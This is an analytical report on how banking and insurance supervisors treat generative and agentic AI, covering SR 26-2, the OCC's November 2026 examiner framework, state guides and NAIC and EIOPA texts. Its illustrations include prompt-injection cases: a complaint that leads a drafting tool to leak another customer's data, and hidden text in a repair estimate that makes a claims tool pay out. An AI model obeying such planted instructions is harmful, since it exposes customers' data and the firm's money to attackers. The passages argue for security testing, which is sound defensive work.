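Supporters of the change say banks had turned flexible advice into a rigid routine. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), industry feedback and OCC comments indicated that SR 11-7 was being applied more prescriptively than intended, especially at community banks. The law firm Davis Polk says many people viewed it as overly prescriptive. Both firms advise banks, and neither gives figures for how many products SR 11-7 delayed. The OCC had already addressed part of the problem in 2025, when it told community banks that its guidance did not require annual model validation.

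In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group, urged the government to clarify how the existing guidance on models and suppliers applied to AI. It also asked for an "innovation-centric approach" and for agency staff to learn more about AI, to ease concerns it considered ungrounded. The exclusion made clear that the model guidance does not apply to LLMs, but it did not help a bank decide how many complaint drafts to test.

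In American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Chris Stanley argues that validating generative AI before release is "nearly impossible" because vendors update the models continuously and staff find uses for them that the developers never expected. He also argues that going without AI is risky. Criminals can use AI to find flaws in a bank's software, and a bank will be less safe if its validation rules keep it from defending itself with similar tools.

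The first claim is too strong for a product as narrow as the complaint drafter. An LLM normally changes only when the vendor or the bank changes it, so a bank that can hold the version fixed can test it on the kinds of complaint it will handle. Those tests cannot prove that every future letter will be right, but testing a scorecard does not prove that all its future scores will be right either. Stanley's claim is much more convincing for a general-purpose assistant, because the bank has no defined set of tasks to sample from.

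The argument about defensive tools supports flexible guidance more than it supports excluding generative and agentic AI. Under SR 11-7, a bank could already use a model before completing its validation, if it added controls. If banks still delayed deploying useful security tools, the agencies could have told them to use that option. Stanley says that banks' existing duties to manage risk still apply despite the exclusion.

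### Did the agencies leave a gap?

An opinion piece in American Banker agrees that SR 11-7 did not suit LLMs and that the uncertainty was slowing careful deployment, but objects that the agencies removed one framework without supplying another. It argues that examiners will still ask banks how they test and challenge their AI, and that banks will have to devise their own answers.

The piece also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found SR 11-7 to be a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. It infers too much from this when it says the guidance carried "full supervisory expectation regardless of its label". The Act uses "rule" broadly, to decide what agencies must submit to Congress, so a policy statement can be a rule under the Act without binding a bank. The claim is still fair as a description of practice, since many banks evidently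 treated SR 11-7 as compulsory.

Agents make the gap more serious, according to the same piece, because SR 11-7 dealt with individual models, whereas agents pass work to one another and can spread each other's mistakes. SR 11-7 covered this better than the piece suggests, since it asked banks to consider how models depend on each other and to test how one model's results affect others that use them. SR 26-2 keeps the idea of aggregate risk but does not apply it to agents, which may need it most. If a complaint passes through ten agents and each handles its step correctly 98 per cent of the time, all ten will get it right only about 82 per cent of the time, assuming independent errors. A validator who tested each agent separately might miss the higher error rate of the whole chain.

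State attorneys general have urged Congress to tighten supervision as the agencies loosen it (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked supervisors to scrap their recent limits on examiners' criticism of banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Harker (2026) is more relaxed, arguing in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some of the tools they need.

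Harker's argument depends on what examiners can do when a bank gives a bad answer. If a bank admits that it never measured the complaint drafter's error rate, the examiner cannot cite SR 26-2, which excludes the product and does not bind the bank anyway. The OCC and FDIC's new limits on formal criticism might well prevent examiners from formally criticizing the bank over an untested complaint drafter until it had misled a great many customers.

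The agencies probably left out more than they needed to. They could have dropped the parts of conceptual soundness that do not work for LLMs and kept effective challenge, monitoring and outcomes analysis, which do not depend on understanding a model's inner workings. Such guidance would still not have been binding, but a validator in a dispute with a launch manager could have cited it. The validator now has to rely on the bank's own policy, which senior management can change.

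### What banks do without federal guidance

The piece in American Banker says, without citing a survey, that most institutions have an AI governance committee, a ban on unapproved tools and a list of approved ones. It argues that these measures can make it look as if the bank has dealt with a risk. A bank that bans tools also needs evidence that staff follow the ban.

Some banks are said to validate generative models even though the guidance excludes them. That would be sensible for a large bank that already employs validators and expects examiners to ask questions. But it is hard to find US banks that have described such work publicly, or any count of how many do it. McKinsey's figures on validation standards cover only European banks, which answer to different supervisors. *Model risk in the age of generative AI* (Xiao, 2026), which appeared four days before the new guidance, described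 banks as racing to understand the risks of multi-purpose bots, which suggests they may not have settled on a method.

Examiners give banks another reason to keep testing. By June 2026, supervisors had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to a Reuters report summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the state supervisors' umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that state examiners may use, as Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, so these materials could reach many small banks for which SR 26-2 is rarely relevant, even for ordinary models.

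Banks can also adopt a voluntary framework. The best known is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in 2023. Under its four headings, the bank would decide who is responsible for the complaint drafter (govern), list the data it uses and the people it could harm (map), test its error rate and resistance to attack (measure), and then fix, restrict or withdraw it (manage).

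NIST wrote the framework for every industry, so it does not specify what error rate a bank should accept or who should approve an exception. In February 2026 the Treasury Department published a more detailed version for financial firms, which it developed with the industry. A firm answers a questionnaire about how far it has adopted AI, then works through control objectives suited to that stage. A small bank with one chatbot can therefore start with a shorter list than JPMorgan would need.

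A voluntary framework is weak under competitive pressure because the bank most tempted to rush a product is also free to ignore the framework. It can still be useful inside a bank whose board has adopted it, since a reviewer can then ask which control objective the launch manager proposes to skip. In March 2026, bank trade groups urged the government to keep guidance on agentic AI voluntary, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026).

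### Why a validated model can still be insecure

A bank could apply SR 11-7 in full to its complaint drafter and still release an insecure product. Validators check whether a model is sound and fit for its purpose. It takes a security review to examine what someone could deliberately make it do. Neither the 2011 guidance nor the 2026 guidance discusses an attacker who chooses the model's inputs.

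If the drafter could search all customers' records and got 99 per cent of its letters right, it would probably pass validation. But a criminal could use prompt injection in a complaint to make the drafter put another customer's address and recent payments in the reply. If a hurried employee approved the letter, the bank would post that data to the criminal.

A different drafter might have access only to the complaint it is answering and the bank's published rules. It has no private records to leak, so it could easily pass a security review. But it should fail validation if it gives the wrong appeal deadline in 8 per cent of its letters.

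Validators could miss the first problem even with a large sample. If one ordinary complaint in 10,000 triggered the leak, a test of 1,000 complaints would have a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing. But a criminal does not pick complaints at random, so a failure that validators reasonably call very rare may happen almost every time someone tries to cause it.

The two kinds of review can also conflict. Security staff may stop the drafter from searching customers' records, and it then writes a worse reply because it can't check whether a customer was charged twice. Validators may ask for the drafter to have access to more documents to improve its accuracy, but each new source gives attackers another place to plant text. Whichever team makes the last change, the other should repeat its tests, but a bank close to its launch date may be tempted to skip that step.

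The exclusion of generative AI therefore removed little security testing directly. SR 11-7 did call for banks to let only approved people change a model's code and to log every change, but SR 26-2 drops that passage for all models. The larger effect on security debt is probably indirect, because effective challenge called for someone independent, competent and influential enough to restrict a product, who could also have insisted on an attack test. In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework, intended mainly for generative and agentic AI, in which testing and cybersecurity are separate components.

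## The OCC's November 2026 framework for bank examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC addressed the systems that the April guidance had left out. Its *Super Intelligence* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-54, gives examiners a framework for assessing how banks use AI, mainly generative AI and AI agents, in ordinary business such as lending, payments and customer service. According to Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026), the OCC called it the first guidance on how examiners should look into banks' AI. The framework gives examiners a long list of things to ask about, but limits on what they may formally criticise, which took effect two days earlier, reduce their power to act on the answers.

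### What the framework contains

Despite its title, the document is about AI in the ordinary sense rather than machines that surpass humans. An executive order published on 2 October had adopted the term "super intelligence" (SI), which the OCC uses for everything that federal law calls artificial intelligence, plus the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". In practice SI means AI, because examiners cannot inspect a technology's promise or potential. The legal definition is broad enough to include a machine-learning credit-scoring model, but the OCC leaves such models to the April guidance and describes the new framework as "more applicable" to generative and agentic systems.

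The OCC prepared the document with the help of AI, and a person reviewed and approved it. It has sixteen components, which the OCC groups into six "pillars". Human oversight and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if its output or action is wrong | Risk classification |
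| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human approval and monitoring, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Who watches the system and who answers for it | Governance, human approval and monitoring, performance monitoring, reporting |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and keep working | Operational resilience, cybersecurity |
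| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Testing, documentation, vendor risk, internal audit |

The framework's underlying principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's "failure or misuse" grow. A system that could do more harm may need tighter limits on its actions, closer human oversight and more independent validation. By covering misuse, the framework improves on the model risk guidance, which never discussed attackers.

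### The components that bear on security

Suppose a bank uses a powerful LLM to help staff draft internal memos and a simple program to pay customers' bills. The program reads the amount and account number from fixed fields in a customer's electronic bills and pays anything up to $2,000 without approval. It follows a few written rules and contains no LLM, but the OCC uses the word "agent" for simple rule-based systems too.

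The bank can begin by recording what the bill-paying agent is for. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists what such a record may cover, including what the system is not designed to do, which data it may reach, what actions it could take, and "who or what" may invoke it. The bank might record that the agent may not add payees or raise its own limit, and that no other agent may give it orders. A security tester can then try to make the agent break each of these rules. The bank may update the record after a material change, when an old list of permissions is most likely to be wrong.

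The OCC distinguishes a "human in the loop", who approves each action before it happens, from a "human on the loop", who watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in. Either kind of control can fail at high volume. An employee who approves 2,000 payments in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each, too little for a proper review. If the bill payer sends 20 payments a minute and a monitor needs five minutes to notice a fault and stop it, 100 payments worth up to $200,000 will have gone out. The OCC lists operating volume among the factors that may determine how closely people should be involved.

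Under the framework's cybersecurity component, a bank may treat the breadth of an agent's permissions as part of its "attack surface", meaning all the places where an attacker could try to do damage. This is useful when a product has a launch deadline, because a team that cannot finish testing a permission in time can remove it and make the product safer without new technology. The component also extends ordinary security work, such as managing logins, protecting data and responding to incidents, to the AI system and the infrastructure beneath it.

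How much testing a system gets, and how independent the testers are, may depend on how important its use is. According to Morrison Foerster, monitoring may cover rare but harmful events as well as average performance. For example, a system that pays 99.9 per cent of bills correctly performs very well on average, but it could be sending all the remaining payments to one criminal.

The OCC places vendor risk under "assurance", alongside testing and audit, so examiners are mainly concerned with the bank's evidence that a vendor's controls work. Under other components, a bank may adapt its validation for models that change continuously and recheck privacy whenever the model or its provider changes. This improves on the OCC's 2017 bulletin on new products, but it still depends on vendors telling the bank about their updates.

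For its more autonomous systems, a bank may also document and test how it would detect a failure, suspend the system and carry on without it. Carrying on without it could be expensive. If the bill payer handles 4,000 bills a day and a clerk can handle 100, the bank would need 40 clerks to replace it. Few banks would keep 40 clerks on standby, so the bank has to decide in advance which bills can wait.

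These plans may cover outside agents, such as Meta's Muse, that reach the bank through its app or website. The bank can switch off its own bill payer, but it can only disconnect an outside agent, and only if it recognises the agent. Even a bank that bans such agents needs a plan for them, since some customers will share their passwords anyway.

Two of the less technical components, governance and reporting, may matter more for hurried releases. Under governance, a bank may give someone authority to approve or refuse a system at "meaningful lifecycle gates", which would presumably include its release. Under reporting, managers may receive a list of control exceptions as well as incidents, so people senior enough to pay for repairs would learn about security debt. But the OCC says only that a bank "may" do these things, so a launch manager who wants to skip them can point out that they are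 optional.

### Ranking the two systems

The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting AI systems into risk tiers. Morrison Foerster lists nine factors that could be relevant to a system's classification, and five of them are enough to compare the drafting assistant with the bill payer. The scores below are invented and run from 1 (least risky) to 5 (most risky). Another reviewer might well choose different ones.

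| Factor | Drafting assistant | Bill payer |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of a failure | 2: a misleading memo, which colleagues may correct | 4: customers lose money |
| Reversibility | 1: staff can delete the draft | 5: the bank may never recover the payment |
| Autonomy | 1: an employee decides whether to use the text | 4: it acts alone up to a limit |
| Data sensitivity | 4: staff may show it confidential papers | 3: it handles names, bills and account numbers |
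| Permissions | 2: it reads files that an employee opens | 5: it moves money |
| Total | 10 | 21 |

The assistant uses far more sophisticated technology and scores higher on data sensitivity. The bill payer still rates as much riskier because it can act alone and cause harm that the bank may not be able to undo. The OCC gives a similar example, in which a simple agent that can start transactions may present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

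The simpler system can be riskier even if it makes far fewer mistakes. Suppose each system handles 10,000 items a month. The assistant makes errors in 5 per cent of its drafts, and each of those drafts takes $10 of staff time to fix, or $5,000 in total. The bill payer sends 0.1 per cent of its payments to the wrong account, but ten lost payments of $2,000 each come to $20,000. Even if the bank recovers half of that money, the bill payer's errors still cost twice as much as the assistant's.

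A bank can lower a system's tier by limiting what the system may do. If the bill payer could pay only companies that the customer had already approved, a mistaken payment would go to a known company that could return it. If the customer also had to confirm each payment, the bill payer would have almost no autonomy. The scores might then fall to 3 for consequence, 2 for reversibility, 1 for autonomy and 3 for permissions. Data sensitivity would stay at 3, making the total 12, close to the drafting assistant's.

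This gives managers a good reason to add controls, but also a reason to exaggerate them. Suppose the bank releases the bill payer in the lower tier, then drops the confirmation step because customers keep abandoning payments. The autonomy score returns to 4 and the total rises to 15. The bank may reassess a system after a material change, but somebody has to notice that removing one screen was material, and the person who removed it to improve sales may be reluctant to say so.

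Another weakness of adding up scores is that several low scores can offset a very high one. If the drafting assistant became able to search every customer's records, a hasty reviewer might raise only data sensitivity, from 4 to 5. The total would rise by one point, even though the change could expose the whole customer base. A safer method would put any system with at least one 5 in the top tier, but more products would then need a full review, which a bank in a hurry would want to avoid.

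The OCC is right to rank by consequences first, but the type of technology also matters for security. The bill payer reads fixed fields, so instructions hidden in a bill have no effect on it, though a false account number can still send a payment to the wrong account. If the bank rebuilt it around an LLM to read paper invoices, its permissions and the damage it could do would stay the same, but attackers would have a new way to cause that damage. All five scores could remain unchanged. The reviewer therefore has to consider how likely an attack is to succeed as well as how much damage it would do, and can learn the likelihood only by testing.

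### What legal force it has

The framework is a tool for examiners. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC says the framework does not establish supervisory expectations, enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements, and that banks need not use it to assess themselves. It is therefore weaker than ordinary supervisory guidance, which describes good practice for banks. The OCC still expects banks to operate safely and obey the law, whatever technology they use.

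Under the framework, examiners sort AI risks into the types supervisors already use, such as credit, compliance and operational risk, rather than into a new one. If the bill payer sends money to the wrong account, the examiner should treat this as operational risk to which AI contributed. Banks may set a separate "risk appetite" for AI, meaning the amount of risk the board will accept, but they don't have to.

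Using the existing risk categories makes sense, because a customer who loses $2,000 is harmed equally whether the cause was an AI system or a clerk. But the OCC also says it does not mean to imply any requirement to add up AI risk across the bank. A bank could then list ten products that depend on the same LLM as ten modest operational risks, without having to report that a single flaw could affect them all. A careful bank would add them up anyway, and internal reports may include such shared dependencies.

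The document doesn't bind banks, but it will probably influence them anyway. Schroeder reports that banks typically comply closely with guidance of this kind. Within two weeks, lawyers were advising banks on how to prepare. PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI* (2026) describes an analysis by Alexander Boyd of the law firm Polsinelli, who suggested that banks document what their AI tools may do, what customer data they can reach and who can shut them down. Boyd also urged banks to review vendor contracts and incident plans, particularly for agents that can change account records or carry out transactions. A bank that follows this advice may discover a permission it had forgotten, but it may also complete the documentation without removing that permission.

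### What an examiner can do about weak controls

Suppose an examiner visits a bank that has rebuilt its bill-payment program around an LLM. The program can now pay accounts it has never paid before. Nobody has tested it against prompt injection or rehearsed switching it off.

The examiner can ask for the bank's records, question the people responsible, and offer a supervisory observation, which the bank may ignore. Under the OCC's regulation, in a copy published by CustomsMobile, examiners may not formally criticize a bank for departing from guidance, but they may refer to guidance for examples of safe and sound conduct. It is unclear how far an examiner could use the new framework this way, since the OCC has said that the framework sets no expectations for banks.

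If the bank has broken no law, a matter requiring attention would depend mainly on actual or expected harm to its finances. Suppose the examiner estimates that criminals could divert $1 million through the bill payer. That is 0.01 per cent of annual profit at a bank that earns $10 billion a year, but 20 per cent at one that earns $5 million. The same flaw could therefore justify formal criticism at the small bank and only an observation at the large one, although customers could lose the same amount at both.

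However, under the OCC's revised enforcement policy, the agency may take action against a large or complex bank for practices that would not bring the same response at a community bank, according to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*. So a large bank cannot assume its size protects it. But the examiner would still have to meet the legal tests, and a flaw in one product may not be enough to justify action.

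The bank's failure to test makes the examiner's job harder. To say that the bill payer could reasonably be expected to cause material harm, the examiner needs some estimate of how often attacks would succeed. The best evidence would be the bank's own test results, but it has none. The examiner could point to published tests of other agents, but their success rates vary so widely that the bank could easily find a low one to cite in response. A bank that had tested the program and found a serious flaw would have given the examiner much stronger evidence. The limits on criticism may therefore give banks a small incentive not to test.

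An examiner may find it easier to criticise an agent that exposes account records, because that could violate the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act.

The prospect of an observation does little to change a bank's incentives. In the two-bank game, rushing raised a bank's payoff by 1, so an examiner would deter it only with a penalty of at least 1. A polite comment that the board may never see is unlikely to be a large enough penalty, but a formal criticism that the board has to answer might be.

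### Whether the limits on criticism make sense

One argument for the limits is that examiners and boards have limited time. According to Compliance Alliance, the OCC's revisions focus attention on issues that materially affect safety, soundness and compliance, and make enforcement more proportionate and predictable. The OCC also published, for the first time, its internal policy on matters requiring attention, so bankers can see the standard an examiner has to meet. A board that has to respond formally to every incomplete inventory and late policy update may have little time left to review an AI agent that moves money. Fear of criticism could also discourage a bank from adopting an AI tool that would find flaws in its old systems.

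The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked supervisors to scrap the limits because of the cyber risks from AI. The objection is especially persuasive for security weaknesses. Bad loans usually show signs of trouble before they ruin a bank, as borrowers begin to miss payments, but an AI agent with excessive permissions may cause no losses until an attacker finds it. Most of the missing patches at South Korean financial firms had presumably done little visible harm before the autumn of 2026. An American examiner who found the same patches missing a year earlier might have struggled to show that they could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm.

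However, issuing more formal criticisms does not always get problems fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers, according to the Federal Reserve's review. Supporters of the limits can argue that examiners had buried the bank's most serious problems in a long list, while opponents can argue that examiners had noticed the problems and should have forced the bank to act sooner. Both arguments are reasonable, and neither is a reason for examiners to have stayed silent.

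The limits seem sensible for incomplete paperwork, but much less so for agents that can move money or read many customers' records. Supervisors could keep the general rule and still let examiners formally require an attack test for those few systems. The test would cost the bank far less than most formal orders, and its result would show whether any further criticism was justified.

### What examiners were already asking

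Examiners had been questioning banks about AI for months before the OCC gave them a framework. By June, the OCC and the Federal Reserve had made AI a topic in every routine examination, according to a Reuters report summarised by Tolomia (2026). They asked, in writing and in person, how banks used AI in higher-risk work such as lending, checking customers' identities and screening them against sanctions lists. The agencies treated this mainly as fact-finding and did not require particular practices.

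By October the questions were more about security. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that three leading US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking about advanced models. They asked whether banks used Chinese-developed technology or AI agents in cyber defence, and whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and neither describes how banks answered.

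The question about Chinese technology covers two situations with different risks. A bank might send customers' data to a service in China, or it might download a Chinese model and run it on its own computers. In the second case the data can stay at the bank, but the model may still have hidden flaws. The OCC's risk classification considers where a system comes from, among other factors, so examiners can now use the bank's answer when they classify a system.

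A system should not be placed in a lower tier because its purpose is reassuring. For example, a cyber defence agent that can shut down servers or lock accounts to stop an intruder has very broad permissions, and an attacker who misled it could use them to disrupt the bank. A bank may reasonably accept that risk, because waiting for human approval may be too slow, but it should test the agent at least as hard as it tests the bill-paying agent.

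The November framework applies only to the OCC's examiners. Examiners at the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the state agencies may ask about the same risks differently. The proposed guidance on third-party risk could eventually make examiners' approach to vendors more consistent across agencies.

### The state guide and the attorneys general

In September, before the OCC released its framework, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the umbrella group for state supervisors, published an examination guide for AI. PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) reports that the guide sorts systems into risk tiers, as the OCC's framework does, and also covers generative AI. But the ready-made questions and document requests that Pape reported may influence a bank more than the OCC's list of considerations. If an examiner's standard request includes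 a record of who can shut an agent down, a bank that lacks this record will probably write one before the visit.

The two documents also cover different firms. The state guide applies to many small banks, while the OCC supervises the main banks of JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citigroup and Wells Fargo. States also oversee financial companies that are not banks. PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) reports that states are making both groups' AI part of routine supervision and expect firms to document how they use it. The OCC disclaimed any such expectations. A small state bank with one chatbot could therefore face more specific questions than a national bank with hundreds of AI products, though examiners have far more time to spend on the national bank.

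Some state attorneys general also wanted stronger federal action, and in a letter reported on 24 September they warned Congress that AI threatened the financial system. According to Pape, federal agencies had spent the year placing agentic AI outside their guidance, and the attorneys general wanted Congress to take the opposite approach. The OCC's framework, published six weeks after the letter was reported, partly addresses that complaint because it covers agents directly, but it gives no one new power to make a bank fix an agent.

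Attorneys general have their own reasons for turning to Congress. They can sue a national bank for breaking certain state laws, but federal law generally prevents them from inspecting it, so they may learn about a badly controlled agent only after customers complain. Congress could require banks to run tests before releasing agents that move money. An examiner could then criticise a bank for breaking that law without first showing that the bank's own finances would suffer.

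## How insurers and their supervisors handle AI from outside vendors

State officials have much more direct power over insurers than over national banks, because the states license and examine US insurers. An insurer's home state leads supervision of its finances, and each state where it sells policies can inspect how it treats customers there. An insurer that sells in 30 states may have to answer questions from 30 insurance departments about the same AI product.

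Insurers also rely heavily on other companies' data and models. A home insurer may buy aerial photographs of roofs, credit-based scores and wildfire forecasts, and may now license an LLM too. Customers rarely see how these affect them. A policyholder whose claim takes six weeks cannot tell that software put it in the slow queue, whereas a bank customer can spot a wrong payment on a statement. Insurance supervisors have therefore concentrated on whether AI treats customers unfairly and have written much less about whether someone could attack it.

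### Reviewing a tool that sorts claims

Suppose a home insurer that receives 20,000 claims a month wants to rent an LLM tool from a vendor. The tool reads each claim form and the photographs, emails and repair estimates that come with it, then routes the claim to an adjuster, to fraud investigators or to quick payment. If the tool routes a claim of up to $3,000 to quick payment, the insurer pays it without an adjuster reading it, so the tool in effect decides whether to pay small claims.

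Compliance staff would check for unfair treatment. They could run 2,000 old claims through the tool, then run them again with only the customer's address changed. If the tool sends 4 per cent of the originals and 6 per cent of the altered copies to the fraud investigators, changing the address has led to 40 more referrals. Validators would compare the tool's choices with those of experienced adjusters.

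Security staff worry instead about manipulation, because many of the documents come from people who gain if the tool makes a mistake. The customer was the victim in the earlier example of the doctored plumber's invoice, but here the customer or a builder may be the attacker. A dishonest builder could hide a passage in a repair estimate telling the tool that the insurer has already verified the damage and should pay at once.

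If the builder does this in 20 claims a month and it works half the time, the insurer loses up to $30,000 a month. Suppose 8,000 claims a month go to quick payment. The ten bad ones are one in 800, too few to show up in the tool's average accuracy or in the fairness test. A random audit of 100 quick payments a month would have about a 12 per cent chance of including at least one of them. An attack test before release would be much more likely to find the weakness.

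The insurer could also have an adjuster confirm every quick payment for the first few months. A manager who has promised lower costs will be tempted to skip that stage, because the savings begin only when the adjusters stop reading the claims.

### The commissioners' model bulletin

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members are the state supervisors, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023. It is a template that each state's insurance department can issue under its own name. NAIC (2023) bases the bulletin on existing state laws against unfair trade practices and unfair claims handling, and allows insurers to comply with those laws in ways the bulletin does not describe. The bulletin therefore works much like supervisory guidance, though the laws it is based on are binding.

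Under the bulletin, an insurer should have a written programme for any AI that makes or supports regulated decisions, including claims decisions. Senior managers who answer to the board should be responsible for the programme. It should cover each system from design to retirement, whoever built it, and include a process for telling affected customers that AI is in use. Controls should be stricter where a wrong decision could harm customers more.

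Under the bulletin, an insurer should investigate a vendor and its AI product before relying on them. "Where appropriate and available", its contracts should provide for audits or auditors' reports and require the vendor to cooperate with regulators' inquiries. The insurer should then use its audit rights. The bulletin doesn't recommend a term requiring notice of security incidents or changes to the model, though the claims tool's security reviewer would want notice of both. An examiner may, however, ask to see any contract terms on data security.

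The bulletin is mainly about unfair outcomes. The programme is meant to prevent an "adverse consumer outcome", which means a decision by the insurer that harms a customer and breaks insurance standards. This definition excludes a leak of claim files, which is not a decision, and a payment to the dishonest builder, which harms the insurer. Only one item in the recommended controls deals directly with security, and it covers the protection of private information and unauthorised access to models. The bulletin applies to AI agents, because its definition of an AI system allows for "varying levels of autonomy". It mentions constraints on automation but does not specifically address an agent's permissions.

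NAIC's Insurance Data Security Model Law, which many states have enacted, requires insurers to have a written security programme based on a risk assessment and to oversee outside suppliers. Insurers also need procedures for testing the security of software they buy, where the risk assessment makes this appropriate. A supervisor in a state that has enacted the law could ask whether the insurer tested the claims tool with simulated attacks before using it, though the law dates from 2017 and does not mention prompt injection.

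An NAIC representative told a meeting that about half of US states had adopted the bulletin in full or in part by April 2026 (Hilton, 2026, *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails*). Some of the remaining states have their own rules. Colorado, for example, regulates how certain insurers use outside consumer data and algorithms.

### The questions examiners will ask

A written programme may have little effect on what staff do, so NAIC has been drafting questionnaires that examiners can use to check what happens in practice. Trade groups heavily criticised the project before its trial began, according to Hilton in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. Twelve states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, started the trial in March 2026. NAIC renamed the document the "AI Risk Evaluation Supplement" to make clear that it is not a certification, a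 rating system or a new law, as PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) explains. Insurers may still have to answer it, because states plan to rely on their examination powers and some could make taking part compulsory, according to Mondaq's *What to Do If You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*.

Version 5.0 of the supplement, which NAIC (2026) prepared for public comment in September, has four parts. An examiner can begin by asking how many AI systems an insurer uses in each area of its business. If the answers suggest a risk, the examiner can ask for the insurer's AI programme, details of its high-risk models, and the data behind them.

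Version 5.0 defines agentic AI as systems that pursue objectives over several steps without human input at each one, and it includes a question about how the insurer assesses autonomy and reversibility. However, the form counts generative and agentic models in a single column, so a program that drafts letters would look the same as one that pays claims. The form has questions about protecting customers' data and testing vendors' products, but none about whether the insurer has tried to mislead its AI with planted text. The insurer also sets its own criteria for "high-risk", so it could avoid the most detailed questions by rating the claims tool as moderate, unless the examiner challenges the rating.

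The supplement could still provide some of the missing evidence on hurried releases. Examiners can ask how many AI systems an insurer introduced in recent months, and when it launched and last tested each high-risk model. With answers from a few hundred insurers, the states could check whether the companies that release the most systems test them least often. The answers are confidential, so outsiders would see the results only if the states published totals.

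NAIC planned two more drafts, with a vote on version 7.0 at its autumn meeting. The working group in charge scheduled a session there for 16 November, according to NAIC's *2026 Charges* (2026). If NAIC adopted a version, each state could still choose whether to use it and could change the questions.

California's insurance department is separately asking insurers how they use AI and has scheduled a public workshop (Insurance Journal, *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned*, 2026). The state will also require insurers to assess how AI and cyber threats could affect their finances (Insurance Journal, *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers*, 2026). That requirement treats a security failure as a risk to the insurer's own finances, which the model bulletin largely does not.

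### Supervising the vendors themselves

State supervisors usually have no direct authority over a company that sells insurers an LLM. A second NAIC group has been trying to close that gap. NAIC's December draft, *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2025), covered vendors in pricing, underwriting (deciding whom to insure), claims, marketing and fraud detection. In February 2026 the life insurers' trade association objected that a compulsory scheme was unnecessary because the model bulletin already dealt with vendors (Gyger and Bayerle (2026), in *Third-Party Regulatory Framework Exposure*). By March the group was considering comments that might narrow the scheme, according to Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026).

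NAIC's July draft, *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026), describes a voluntary registry whose first phase covers only pricing and underwriting in property and casualty insurance, such as home and car policies. Lobbying may explain only part of this limited scope. According to NOLHGA (2025), the association of state life and health guaranty funds, the NAIC group had chosen to start there by November 2025 because most states already review those prices and know the models.

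A vendor that registers would describe its governance, list the insurers that bought its products and report important changes to them. Every year a senior leader would have to attest that the vendor's controls work. Registration is voluntary, but if a vendor refuses a regulator's request for information, the regulator could bar insurers from using its product, which is a stronger threat than most individual insurers could make.

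The first phase would not cover the claims tool, because sorting claims is neither pricing nor underwriting. It might also leave out the company that supplies the LLM inside a pricing product, since that company sells a general model and not a "pricing model". The draft does not specifically require attack testing. Regulators would have access to the registry, but NAIC does not say that insurers would, so an insurer would still need a contract term that requires advance notice of changes. Insurers would remain fully responsible for whatever they use.

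### The European opinion

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) published an opinion on AI governance and risk management in August 2025. It is addressed to national supervisors and covers how existing EU insurance law applies to AI systems that the EU's AI Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk. The Act's high-risk category includes pricing and risk assessment for individuals in life and health insurance, so a European insurer's claims tool would normally fall under the opinion.

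Like the US bulletin, the opinion calls for controls proportionate to risk, good data, documentation, fairness, explanations and human oversight, and holds insurers responsible for AI they buy. It emphasizes security more, calling on insurers to keep AI systems accurate, robust and secure throughout their use and linking this to binding EU rules on technology risk. It has no separate rules for agents, but its definition of AI is broad enough to include them.

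| Text | Status in late 2026 | Treatment of security | Reach over agents | Covers the claims tool? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIC model bulletin | Adopted in full or in part by about half the states | One item, on private data and access to models | Yes, through a broad definition | Yes |
| NAIC examiners' supplement | Draft, scheduled for a vote in November | Data protection, but not resistance to attack | Yes, by name | Yes, if the examiner asks about claims |
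| NAIC vendor framework | Draft of a first phase | Nothing specific | Only in pricing and underwriting | No |
| EIOPA opinion | Published in August 2025 | Robustness and cybersecurity throughout use | Yes, through a broad definition | Yes, in the EU |

### What insurers use and what they can show

The best US figures on adoption come from surveys that groups of states ran through the NAIC. The states used their examination powers to collect the answers, which made these surveys harder for insurers to decline than a consultancy's.

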